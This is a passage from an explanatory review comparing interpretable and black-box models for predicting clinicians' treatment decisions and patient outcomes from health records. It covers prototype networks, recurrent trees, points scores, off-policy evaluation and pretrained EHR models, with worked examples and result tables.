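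*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that a tree that is both small and faithful may not exist for every problem. It proposes a separate tree for each group of patients, such as those in surgical and cardiac intensive care, because doctors already expect the rules to differ between these groups. The penalty applies to whichever group has the longest paths, so if the paths in three units average 3, 4 and 12 questions, it applies to the third. A penalty on the total could instead lead the program to give everyone in one unit the same prediction, which needs no questions but is useless to the doctors there. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the groups before training, and a poor choice could leave a group with a tree that is still too long to read.

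## The direct comparison: four treatment decisions, eight kinds of model

The published results for POETREE and ProSeNet came from their developers, and researchers tend to tune their own model more carefully than its rivals. Matsson and colleagues trained both designs on the same patients, together with an RNN and several simpler models. They had invented neither design, though Matsson and Johansson had already published a prototype model for sepsis. All their scores are for predicting the clinician's next action, not the patient's outcome.

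### The four decisions

| | Suspected Alzheimer's disease | Rheumatoid arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to order an MRI scan | Which class of drugs to give | Doses of fluids and vasopressors | Doses of fluids and sedatives |
| Possible actions | 2 | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Patients | 1,605 | 4,391 | 20,932 | 7,977 |
| Measurements at each step | 6 | 33 | 18 | 37 |
| Median length of a history | 3 visits | 5 visits | 13 four-hour periods | 18 four-hour periods |
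| Source | ADNI | CorEvitas registry | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lung disease that can put people in intensive care when it flares up. Each intensive care task involves two treatments, and the researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible actions per task.

The arthritis patients come from an American registry. Each history starts when the patient first receives a biologic or a targeted drug. Doctors usually add these newer treatments when methotrexate or a similar older drug has failed. The eight treatment options include a TNF inhibitor (the most common kind of biologic) alone or with an older drug, older drugs only, and no drug.

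The COPD records had many gaps. The researchers filled some with zeros and others with earlier or later readings from the same patient. The doctor did not have the later readings at the time, so the COPD scores may be somewhat too high for every model.

### Summaries made by hand

The RNN, the prototype network and the recurrent tree received each patient's whole history. Logistic regression, ordinary decision trees and the multilayer perceptron (a neural network without memory) received summaries that Matsson and colleagues made by hand. The simplest summaries contained only the current measurements or only the last treatment. Others combined the two and added running totals of past measurements and treatments, and the most detailed also included the previous one or two visits.

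For the arthritis patient in the earlier example, the last treatment at visit 4 is "no methotrexate" and the running total of methotrexate prescriptions is 2. The four ALT results, 22, 31, 95 and 27, add up to 175. A patient whose ALT had stayed at about 44 would have the same total, so the episode of liver irritation is visible in the maximum but not in the total. The researchers tried totals, averages and maximums, and totals usually gave the best predictions.

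On the scan task they also tested risk scores, which are short cards that give a few whole-number points for each answer.

### A formula rewritten at every visit

The eighth kind of model, contextualized policy recovery, took part only in the scan task because it handles only yes-or-no decisions. Deuschel and colleagues designed it on the assumption that doctors decide mainly from the patient's current condition, while the past affects how they interpret it. A recurrent network $g$ reads everything before today and produces the weights of a small logistic regression, which then makes the prediction from today's measurements:

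$$P(A_t = 1) = \sigma(\theta_t \cdot X_t + b_t), \qquad (\theta_t, b_t) = g(X_1, A_1, \ldots, X_{t-1}, A_{t-1})$$

Suppose an intensive care patient's temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and their creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 2 standard deviations above. If the patient has not had antibiotics, the network might produce a constant of −1, a temperature weight of 0.8 and a creatinine weight of 0. The score is −1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.2, which means a 55% chance of antibiotics. If the patient is already on antibiotics, it might produce a constant of 1.5, a temperature weight of 0.3 and a creatinine weight of −0.6. The score is 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.75, which means a 68% chance.

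The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows what Deuschel and colleagues found in the MIMIC records. Patients on antibiotics usually stayed on them, but were less likely to if their creatinine was high. The researchers suggest this was because doctors were worried about the drugs' effect on the kidneys.

A doctor can check every step from the weights to the prediction but cannot see why the network chose those weights. The method resembles a prototype network, which also has a readable last step after an unreadable encoder. In a second version, a network still chooses the weights, but each past visit adds its own contribution to the score, and the contributions shrink with time. This version reached the same AUROC of 0.72 on the developers' scan task and a slightly lower one for antibiotics (0.79 to 0.80, compared with 0.82).

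### How the models were tuned and scored

Matsson and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and used 20% of the remaining patients to choose between versions of a model. For most kinds of model, they trained five versions with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate or the number of prototypes. They kept the version with the best AUROC for scans and arthritis, or the best accuracy for sepsis and COPD. They repeated the whole process with four other random divisions of the data and averaged the results.

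The prototype networks had 2 to 10 prototypes for the scan and arthritis tasks and 5 to 30 for the intensive care tasks. The recurrent trees made their predictions before any conversion into a flow chart, because converting the trees made the predictions much worse.

The table gives average AUROCs as percentages. "Full summary" means the current measurements, the last treatment and the running totals.

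| | Scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Recurrent tree | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| RNN | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| Contextualized policy recovery | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| Risk score, full summary | 63.7 | – | – | – |
| Logistic regression, full summary | 65.3 | 96.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary tree, full summary | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
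| Multilayer perceptron, full summary | 65.8 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Logistic regression, current measurements only | 56.2 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| Logistic regression, last treatment only | 53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary tree, last treatment only | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |

### Which readable models kept up

The prototype network scored between 0.3 and 1.3 points below the RNN, and the recurrent tree scored between 5 and 19 points below it. Matsson and colleagues write in their abstract that interpretable sequence models "perform on par with black-box models across all tasks", which is true of the prototype network but not of the recurrent tree. In his later thesis, Matsson claims only that the best interpretable model, the prototype network, is comparable to the RNN.

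The 95% confidence intervals show how much the averages could vary:

| | Scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 65.6–67.8 | 96.1–96.4 | 94.7–95.1 | 96.0–96.5 |
| Recurrent tree | 61.0–64.7 | 85.9–94.1 | 69.5–85.5 | 76.1–86.2 |
| RNN | 67.2–68.9 | 96.7–97.0 | 95.7–95.8 | 96.3–96.6 |

For arthritis and sepsis, the intervals for the prototype network and the RNN do not overlap. The prototype network is probably slightly less accurate on these two, but by less than one point. The intervals are rough because they come from only five divisions of the data.

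Simple models with a good summary also did well. The ordinary tree scored 0.3 points below the RNN for arthritis, 0.2 above it for COPD, and slightly above the prototype network on both tasks. The tree has no encoder to take on trust, and anyone can read its questions, although there may be a lot of them. Adding one or two more past visits to the summary made almost no difference. For sepsis, for example, the tree's score rose only from 92.3 to 92.6.

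Sepsis is the task where the prototype network clearly beat the ordinary tree, 94.9 to 92.3. The multilayer perceptron reached 95.3 with the same summary as the tree, so the prototype network's advantage probably does not come mainly from a better memory. The summary contained nearly all the useful information, but the tree and the logistic regression could not combine that information flexibly enough.

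### Why the recurrent tree fell so far behind

On sepsis, the recurrent tree averaged 77.0, lower than the 82.1 that logistic regression reached using only current measurements. The tree's interval includes 82.1, so the difference could be due to chance. But for arthritis, sepsis and COPD, the tree's entire interval is below the score of a logistic regression that uses only the patient's previous treatment.

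Matsson and colleagues do not explain the poor results, so the possible causes below are inferences.

One possible explanation is that each leaf stores a single fixed set of probabilities. Even to predict that doctors will repeat the last treatment, a tree needs a separate leaf for each treatment they might repeat, which means eight leaves for arthritis and up to 25 for sepsis or COPD. A recurrent tree with only eight leaves can produce only eight sets of probabilities for the 25 actions. Ordinary trees have the same restriction, but in the intensive care tasks they could have up to 15 levels of questions and so thousands of leaves. The size of the gap fits this explanation, since the recurrent tree trailed the RNN by 5.2 points with two possible actions, 6.8 with eight, and 18.7 and 14.6 with 25. However, the tasks with 25 actions also have the longest histories, which could be the real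 difficulty.

Another possible cause is unstable training. The recurrent tree's interval for sepsis is 16 points wide, compared with less than half a point for the prototype network, so some of the five trees were probably much better than others. Pace and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck and needed a restart. Five random attempts may also be too few to tune a model with up to eight settings, whereas logistic regression had only one setting with seven possible values. But the prototype network had up to seven settings and did well with five attempts, so the small number of attempts matters only because the recurrent tree is so sensitive to the settings tried.

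A missing input is a less likely cause. In POETREE's published equations, the tree does not directly receive the doctor's earlier actions, which may have hurt it on the antibiotics task. But the recurrent tree here almost certainly had some information about past treatments, because it scored 90.0 for arthritis, where no model scored above 62 from current measurements alone.

On scans, the recurrent tree scored 62.8, very close to the 62 that Pace and colleagues reported for theirs. The RNN scored 68.0, much higher than the 59 for the RNN in their paper, which supports the suspicion that POETREE had only matched a weak baseline.

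### Why the last treatment predicts so much

An ordinary decision tree given only the last treatment scored over 90 on three of the four tasks. Doctors usually continue a treatment, especially if it seems to work. In a later sample of patients from the same arthritis registry, treatment changed at only about 11% of follow-up visits.

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug at 100 of 1,000 visits. At 90 of these the patient was already taking it, and at the other 10 the patient is starting it. At 10 further visits, the doctor stops the drug. A model gives a high probability to every patient who took the drug last time and a low one to everyone else. Its high group includes 90 of the 100 visits with a prescription and only 10 of the 900 without one. Its AUROC is (0.90 + 0.989)/2 = 0.94, although it gets all 20 starts and stops wrong.

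A score in the nineties is therefore less impressive here than it looks. For arthritis, the last treatment alone gives 94.7, and the RNN reaches 96.8 using the whole record. The comparison between readable and black-box models is over a range of about two points, and one model could be much worse than another at predicting changes of drug and still have nearly the same average. A hospital that wants to know why its doctors change treatment needs a separate score for the visits where treatment changes.

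### Scans and the number of visits

Scans do not follow this pattern. Predicting from the last treatment scores only about 54, and no model in the comparison reached 70. Matsson and colleagues suggest that this is because clinics and doctors differ in when they order scans.

The study's timetable may also contribute. Logistic regression scored 65.3 with running totals, but only 56.5 with averages and 57.2 with maximums. Unlike an average, a total preserves information about the number of visits so far. For example, if the patient is assigned to one of three dementia categories at every visit, the totals for the three categories add up to the number of visits. The ADNI protocol scheduled some scans at fixed times after entry, so a model that can count visits can partly recover the schedule.

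A result from Deuschel and colleagues fits the timetable explanation. On a version of the task with only the dementia rating and the last scan result as inputs, they trained a separate logistic regression for each combination of patient features at each time step. This approach reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for their RNN. Neither study tested the explanation directly, but it is a reason not to treat the scan scores as a measure of how well a model captures doctors' judgement.

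### Where the averages mislead

Matsson and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into six groups by how fast their NEWS2 score was changing. NEWS2 is a British early-warning score that combines signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature, and rises as patients get sicker. The table shows how far logistic regression's AUROC fell below the prototype network's in four of these groups.

| Information given to logistic regression | Improving fast | Improving slowly | Worsening slowly | Worsening fast |
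|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last treatment only | 10.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Current measurements only | 12.5% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Full summary | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

The last treatment is less useful for unstable patients than for stable ones because doctors have to keep adjusting unstable patients' doses. Current measurements are slightly more useful for unstable patients. With the full summary, the disadvantage for unstable patients disappears. The remaining gap of about 3% probably comes from the simplicity of logistic regression rather than from missing information about the past.

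A model that uses only the previous treatment is least useful at the start of the stay, when doctors are still working out what the patient needs. There is no previous treatment in the first four-hour period, so the researchers entered a dose of zero for everyone. The model therefore gives every patient the same prediction, which is no better than chance. Later in the stay, the previous treatment predicts almost as well as the whole history.

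For arthritis, the researchers looked separately at visits where the doctor changed the drug. The earlier figure of about 30 leaves for a near-best tree comes from these visits, and it is approximate because the researchers used only one division of the data. They trained 500 ordinary trees on each of four summaries, grouped the trees by size and kept the best in each group. Trees given only the last treatment could not grow beyond about 5 to 10 leaves, because that input allows few distinct splits.

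Simple models can also fail to predict rare treatments. At the same visits, Matsson and colleagues compared the RNN's predictions with those of a logistic regression given the current measurements and the last treatment. The predictions usually matched, but where the RNN predicted one of the less common combinations, an older drug with a biologic other than a TNF inhibitor, logistic regression often predicted a more common treatment. The RNN's prediction is not always what the doctor did, so this comparison shows where the models differ but not which is right.

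### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions of similar size and compared the average prediction in each group with how often the action happened. The calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points. For tasks with more than two actions, they calculated the error for each action and then averaged the errors.

| | Scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
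|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Recurrent tree | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| RNN | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression, full summary | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary tree, full summary | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The errors are smaller with 25 actions mainly because most of those actions have a probability close to zero, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The ordinary tree had a lower error than the RNN on every task. The recurrent tree had a low error for COPD even though it ranked patients poorly. This can happen because a model that gave every patient the overall frequency of each treatment would be well calibrated but could not tell patients apart. Risk scores did worst, with an error of 10.1 points for scans on the full summary, compared with 2.2 for contextualized policy recovery.

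### Predicting the switch separately

An ordinary arthritis tree spends many of its questions on the last treatment. It first sorts patients by the drug they are taking and then asks the same question about disease activity again in each branch. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, avoided this repetition by using two trees. One predicts whether the doctor will change the treatment, and the other predicts the new treatment if there is a change. If $s$ is the probability of a change and $q_k$ is the probability of choosing treatment $k$ when there is one, then

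$$P(A_t = k) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } k \text{ is the current treatment} \\ s\,q_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For patients taking only older drugs, the first tree gives an average chance of a treatment change of 46% if disease activity is high and 28% if it is not. The second tree gives a 55% chance that a patient who changes from older drugs will move to a TNF inhibitor combined with an older drug. For a patient with high disease activity, the probability of moving to that combination is therefore 0.46 × 0.55, or about 25%.

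The researchers added a third tree for the first choice of drug and tested the models on 50 splits of the data. For 1,565 arthritis patients, the three trees reached an AUROC of 94.9, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for an RNN. For 11,482 sepsis patients, using separate trees did not help, and the RNN was slightly ahead (88.1 compared with 86.8). Intensive care staff adjust fluids continually, so "change or continue" is a less natural question there.

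The arthritis result suggests that some of what an RNN learns is simple enough for a person to build into a readable model. It does not show that trees are better than RNNs, because the RNN did not have the same division into separate questions. It is also not a repeat of the 2024 comparison, which selected patients differently and also tested the prototype network and the recurrent tree. Other researchers can get the ADNI and MIMIC data, and the 2024 code is public, so they could rerun three of the four tasks. The fourth uses the arthritis registry, which requires a commercial subscription.

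### Using the models to judge a new policy

Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how patients would do under a different treatment policy. The method described earlier for sepsis gives more weight to patients whose treatment agrees with the new policy. It assumes that doctors at least sometimes gave the treatments the new policy recommends. It also assumes that the model of the doctors' decisions accounts for everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm.

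A crude summary of the history can violate the first assumption even when the record is complete. Suppose 100 arthritis patients have normal liver results today, and 20 of them have had liver trouble on methotrexate before. Doctors prescribe methotrexate to 72 of the 80 patients without a liver history and to 2 of the 20 with one. The drug harms the liver in 5% of patients without that history and 50% of patients with it. If all 100 took it, 14 would be harmed, 4 from the first group and 10 from the second.

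A model that uses only today's measurements gives all 100 patients the same probability of methotrexate, 74%. The 74 patients who took the drug therefore all count equally. On average 3.6 + 1 = 4.6 of them are harmed, so the estimated rate is 6%, less than half the true rate of 14%. A model that includes the liver history gives probabilities of 90% and 10%. Each treated patient without a liver history then counts 1/0.9 = 1.1 times, and each of the two with one counts 10 times. This estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on what happened to those two patients.

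Crude summaries can also make the estimate less stable, because the probabilities multiply over time. If a model gives each treatment the doctor chose a probability of 0.9, the inverse of the product after ten visits is 1/0.9¹⁰ = 2.9. If each probability is 0.6, the inverse is 165. A large inverse can give a few patients so much weight that they dominate the result. Matsson and colleagues calculated the inverse for the arthritis patients and found that it grew much faster when the summary contained only the last treatment, or the last treatment and current measurements, than when it also included the running totals.

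The effective sample size shows how far this has gone:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. If ten patients each have a weight of 1, $n_e$ is 10. If one has a weight of 50 instead, $n_e$ falls to 59²/2,509 = 1.4, so the ten patients provide little more information than one.

In an example from his thesis, Matsson trained a new arthritis treatment policy on half of the 1,565 patients and evaluated it on the other half. The evaluation used about 779 patient histories, but the effective sample size averaged only 3. Making the policy choose each treatment at least 1% of the time raised that average to 5.

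Estimates with very small effective sample sizes can be absurd. In the 2025 sepsis data, about 86% of patients survived under their doctors' care. One such estimate implied that 99% would have survived if staff had chosen the doses at random, but its effective sample size was 1.6 out of 2,297 patients.

Matsson and colleagues tested the more cautious approach of giving each patient the treatment that doctors most often choose for similar patients. For arthritis, this approach had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for policies learned by reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions with the best long-term results. Estimated disease activity was 1.8 points lower than under the doctors' actual decisions, on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. For sepsis, estimated survival was 87%, too close to the doctors' 86% to count as an improvement.

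Even the arthritis estimate could be too optimistic. A doctor who departs from the usual treatment may have noticed something that is not in the record, for example that the patient looks frail or has stopped taking the tablets. If such patients tend to do worse, giving them a weight of zero makes the common treatment look better than it is.

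## The accuracy cost when the target is a patient's outcome

A model that predicts death or a dangerous heart rhythm cannot score well by repeating the last treatment, as a model that predicts doctors' decisions often can. Outcomes also depend on chance and on facts missing from the record, so two patients with identical records may have different outcomes.

Some outcomes depend partly on clinicians' decisions. Staff choose whom to admit to intensive care, so a model that predicts admissions is partly predicting their choices. A readmission requires both an illness and a doctor who admits the patient, and a new diagnosis enters the record only if someone tests for it. Death is the outcome that depends least on what a clinician chooses to record.

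In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods such as neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had a higher AUROC, by a margin equivalent to a rise from 0.75 to 0.81, which suggests that flawed testing produced much of its apparent advantage. The typical study had about 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, so the result may not apply to models that use long patient histories.

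### Readable and black-box models on the same patients

Later comparisons found accuracy gaps of very different sizes. Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues (2024) predicted intensive care admission for patients with symptoms of sepsis at a Dutch hospital in *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among patients in Wuhan and Spain in *A comprehensive benchmark for COVID-19 predictive modeling using electronic health records*. Simon, Trinkley and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, studied a drug side effect that lengthens the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, and can lead to a fatal rhythm. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists results for EHRSHOT, a public set of records from 6,739 Stanford patients.

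| Source | Outcome | Patients | Readable model | Black-box model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilker and colleagues | Intensive care admission | 724 | PatWay-Net, 0.734 | LSTM, 0.757 | 0.02 |
| Zilker and colleagues | Intensive care admission | 724 | Logistic regression, 0.684 | Boosted trees, 0.703 | 0.02 |
| Gao, Zhu and colleagues | Death, Wuhan | 361 | 4C points score, 0.942 | Recurrent network, 0.976 | 0.03 |
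| Gao, Zhu and colleagues | Death, Spain | 4,255 | Decision tree, 0.797 | Recurrent network, 0.879 | 0.08 |
| Simon and colleagues | Long QT interval | 35,639 | Patient clusters, 0.636 | Deep network, 0.776 | 0.14 |
| *CEHR-XGPT* | Intensive care admission | EHRSHOT | Logistic regression, 0.701 | Pretrained transformer, 0.848 | 0.15 |
| *CEHR-XGPT* | Readmission within 30 days | EHRSHOT | Logistic regression, 0.751 | Pretrained transformer, 0.810 | 0.06 |
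| *CEHR-XGPT* | New diagnosis, average | EHRSHOT | Logistic regression, 0.749 | Pretrained transformer, 0.707 | −0.04 |

All scores are AUROCs. Boosted trees are a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person can read any one tree but can't follow the sum of hundreds.

### Where the large gaps come from

In several rows, the readable model had less information than the model it was compared with. The Spanish decision tree received only the measurements at the current time step, while the recurrent network received those from the whole stay so far. The best boosted trees had the same limited data as the single tree and scored 0.851. Using many trees instead of one therefore closed about two thirds of the eight-point gap between the single tree and the recurrent network. The rest may come from the earlier measurements or from the different type of model. Nobody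 gave the single tree a hand-built summary of the stay, such as the lowest oxygen level so far, which might have narrowed the gap. Access to the full history did not guarantee a good score, since a transformer that had it reached only 0.813.

Deep learning had its clearest advantage in the QT study, but the interpretable model there was crude. Simon and colleagues sorted patients by their diagnoses into four clusters, one of which consisted mainly of critical illnesses. The model predicted a patient's risk from their cluster and how many high-risk drugs they took. If no patient takes more than three such drugs, it can produce only 16 different probabilities. The deep network used over 10,000 diagnoses and drugs and had about 12 million parameters.

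At the chosen thresholds, the network must have caught about a third more cases than the clusters, although the two models flagged almost the same number of the 7,128 test patients (2,457 for the network and 2,458 for the clusters). This follows from their F1 scores, which were 0.39 for the network and 0.29 for the clusters. The F1 score is twice the number of cases caught, divided by the number of patients flagged plus the total number of cases, and that divisor was nearly the same for both models. The network overestimated the risk at first, but a simple rescaling of its probabilities corrected this.

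The study did not include a points score or a logistic regression with the same drugs and diagnoses, so it does not show how well a better readable model could have done. It does illustrate a benefit of reading the associations. Ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that can lengthen the QT interval, appeared to protect patients, probably because the patients who receive it are less ill. Intensive treatment similarly explained the apparent benefit of asthma in the pneumonia data.

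Other papers leave simple models out of their comparisons. *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) presents a network that uses attention to trace how one measurement affects later ones. The network reached an AUROC of 0.950 for predicting death in intensive care, and a transformer reached 0.948. The attention did not reduce accuracy, but the paper did not include a points score or a small tree, so a hospital cannot tell how much accuracy either network would add over a simple model.

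### PatWay-Net: adding up histories one variable at a time

PatWay-Net, the model that Zilker and colleagues developed, extends the additive approach of the readable pneumonia model to sequences. Each fixed characteristic, such as age, has its own small network. Each changing measurement has its own separate channel in an LSTM, so the memory of white blood cell counts cannot mix with the memory of lactate levels. The model adds up the results:

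$$\text{score} = b + \sum_l f_l(s_l) + \sum_j g_j(x_{j,1}, \ldots, x_{j,t}) + g_{jk}$$

Here $s_l$ is a fixed characteristic, $x_{j,t}$ is measurement $j$ at step $t$, and $g_{jk}$ is an extra channel for a pair of measurements that affect each other. In this hospital the most useful pair was C-reactive protein and lactate. Suppose a patient's constant is −2.2, low urine output adds 1.0, low blood pressure adds 0.6 and the history of white cell counts adds 0.4. The total is −0.2, which gives a 45% chance of admission. Without the white cell contribution, the chance would be 35%.

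A doctor can check this sum, but the channel for white cells is still a small recurrent network. The effect of today's count depends on earlier counts, so no single curve holds for every patient. The dashboard instead shows the curve for one patient's history.

The restriction lowered PatWay-Net's AUROC by 0.023 compared with an ordinary LSTM. The scores varied by about 0.05 between test runs and there were only 724 patients, so the true reduction could be close to zero or considerably larger. PatWay-Net beat logistic regression by 0.05, but that comparison favours PatWay-Net because logistic regression could not use the sequences. When the researchers tuned and tested the models separately at each of the first 12 steps, a random forest was more accurate than PatWay-Net at nearly all of them.

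Separating the variables can reduce accuracy much more on other data. When the researchers also predicted whether a hospital would reopen a billing case, PatWay-Net scored 0.627 and the LSTM 0.758. They suspect that this task depends more on combinations of variables that PatWay-Net leaves out.

Four clinicians from different hospitals, with five to ten years of experience, looked at the dashboard. All said they would not trust such predictions without an explanation, partly because they have to justify decisions to patients and relatives. They found the curves clearer than SHAP plots and expected the dashboard to increase their trust. The interviews recorded only their opinions and did not test whether they made better decisions or could find errors in the model.

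The age curve slopes downwards, so older patients get a lower predicted chance of intensive care. Zilker and colleagues suggest that the hospital may have had different rules for patients above a certain age. If so, the model has learned whom the hospital admits to intensive care rather than who needs it, and using it to allocate beds could reinforce those rules. The white cell plot also shows a raised risk before the cells have been measured, probably because the program enters zero for a missing result, which looks the same as a dangerously low count. A doctor could spot both problems on the dashboard, although the second is easy to mistake for a finding about the patient.

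### Points scores for deaths in intensive care

Hospitals have used points scores to estimate the risk of death in intensive care since the 1980s. A computer can now choose the variables, thresholds and points together. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, did this with a program called GroupFasterRisk. The risk of death is

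$$P(\text{death}) = \sigma\left(\frac{w \cdot x + w_0}{m}\right)$$

where $x$ is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient is over 80, and $w$ contains the points for each. The points must be whole numbers, and the builder limits how many variables may have any. The divisor $m$ preserves accuracy when the program rounds. Weights of 0.4 and 0.9 would round to 0 and 1, but if $m$ is 10, the card can use 4 and 9 points.

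One published scorecard has 15 variables. A ventilator adds 9 points, age between 60 and 74 adds 7, and cancer that has spread adds 10. A patient with 50 points has a 12.7% risk of death, and one with 60 points has a 29.8% risk. The scorecard uses only the highest and lowest values of each measurement from the first day, so a patient whose blood pressure fell and then recovered can get the same score as one whose blood pressure has just fallen.

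The researchers built the scores with about 30,000 MIMIC patients and tested them again on eICU, a separate database from many American hospitals. The table compares them with scores already in use.

| | Variables | AUROC, MIMIC | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| New card | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |

The 15-variable card was also better calibrated. In MIMIC, SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, while the new card's predicted total was almost exactly right.

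Zhu and colleagues describe their scores as comparable to black-box models. A random forest had the highest AUROC, but it had about a million parameters, while the new scores had at most 82. The program also lets doctors require that predicted risk never falls as a measurement such as bilirubin rises. These constraints improved accuracy at the other hospitals, probably because they removed patterns that existed only by chance in the original data.

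### Why a readable model may be among many good ones

GroupFasterRisk produces a whole collection of cards with nearly equal accuracy, so doctors can pick the one that makes most sense to them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argued in 2022 that such collections are common and often include simple models. They study the set of models whose error is almost as low as the lowest possible:

$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

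$F$ is a large family of models, $L$ is the average error, $f^*$ is the best model in the family, and $\theta$ is the extra error a hospital would tolerate. $R(\theta)$ is the set of models in $F$ whose average error is at most $L(f^*) + \theta$. If every complicated model in $F$ has a simple one nearby that makes similar predictions, then a large enough $R(\theta)$ must contain a simple model. The researchers also found that similar accuracy across very different methods is a practical sign that $R(\theta)$ is large.

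Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger, as Semenova and other colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose chance reverses the outcome for a share $\rho$ of patients. A model that would otherwise be wrong for a share $e$ is now wrong for

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

of them. Without noise, two models with error rates of 5% and 15% are ten points apart. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, the rates become 32% and 36%, only four points apart, so more models fall within the same tolerance. Medical outcomes are noisy, which makes this a good reason to look for a readable model before settling for a black box.

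Having many good models does not guarantee that a simple one will be as accurate. In the Wuhan data, most black-box methods scored between 0.96 and 0.98, a sign that many good models exist, but the single decision tree scored only 0.874. The 4C score, which other researchers had developed earlier, reached 0.942. A points score fitted to these patients might have matched the black-box methods, but nobody tried one. Finding the best whole-number points is also a hard search problem, so a program can miss a good points score even when one exists. GroupFasterRisk uses shortcuts in this search and takes up to two hours on a laptop.

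The argument is weakest for raw signals and text, because simple models of the raw inputs are much less accurate than good complicated ones. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 500 readings per second contains 60,000 numbers. Almost all of them change if the recording starts a tenth of a second later, even though the heart is the same, so a scorecard that gave points for the voltage at 3.2 seconds would be useless. A score that adds points for the word "fever" would also add them when a note says "no fever".

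Before a simple model can use a signal or text, someone has to turn it into meaningful features, such as the heart rate or whether the patient has a fever. If a neural network does this instead, a doctor can follow only the last step of the prediction, as with the prototype models for ECGs.

### What pretraining on health records adds

Researchers can pretrain a model on patient records before choosing an outcome to predict. Many of these models learn to predict the next code in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis, drug or test. Researchers then use the model's embedding of that history to predict a particular outcome, often with logistic regression. The regression is simple, but people can't interpret the embedding values it takes as inputs.

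Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested six foundation models, each with about 120 million parameters. They pretrained each model twice, once on records of millions of New York patients and once on MIMIC-IV. For each task, they also trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on simpler features, such as counts of past events, and reported the best of these as the baseline.

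On 14 prediction tasks in New York, including death, readmission and new diseases, the best pretrained model had an average AUROC rank of 1.8, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. One other pretrained model ranked above the baseline, and four ranked below it. On MIMIC-IV, three ranked above it and three below. Because the baseline could be either logistic regression or boosted trees, these ranks measure the benefit of pretraining, not how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. A small readable model might have done worse than the baseline.

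Pretraining helped most when few patients had known outcomes. The best pretrained model beat the baseline on nearly every task with as few as 100 labelled patients, but the gap often shrank with 100,000. A hospital predicting death has plenty of past cases to learn from, so it may gain little from pretraining.

Rare diseases were an exception, even though their labels are the scarcest. The pretrained models gained little for stroke and for a type of leukaemia, which each affected fewer than 1% of the patients in their task. Further training of the whole network did not reliably help. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may discard information about such rare conditions. The EHRSHOT figures for coeliac disease fit this explanation, with the pretrained transformer scoring 0.557 and logistic regression 0.758.

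The same transformer did best at predicting intensive care admission and long stays, where it beat logistic regression by 15 and 11 points respectively. Both outcomes depend heavily on staff decisions. A model that learns to predict the next code in a record also learns a great deal about how a hospital works, which may partly explain these gains.

Better simple features can remove much of the transformer's advantage. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, grouped the diagnoses and drugs in EHRSHOT into 388 categories and counted how often each appeared in the past year and before that. Using these counts and one visit per patient, boosted trees or TabPFN (a network pretrained on artificial tables) had the highest AUROC on five of eight tasks. The pretrained transformer did not have the highest on any. In *CEHR-XGPT*'s figures, the transformer beat boosted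 trees by an average of five points on three hospital outcomes. The two evaluations chose visits differently, so better features may not explain the whole reversal. The counts are easy to read, but boosted trees and TabPFN are not interpretable models.

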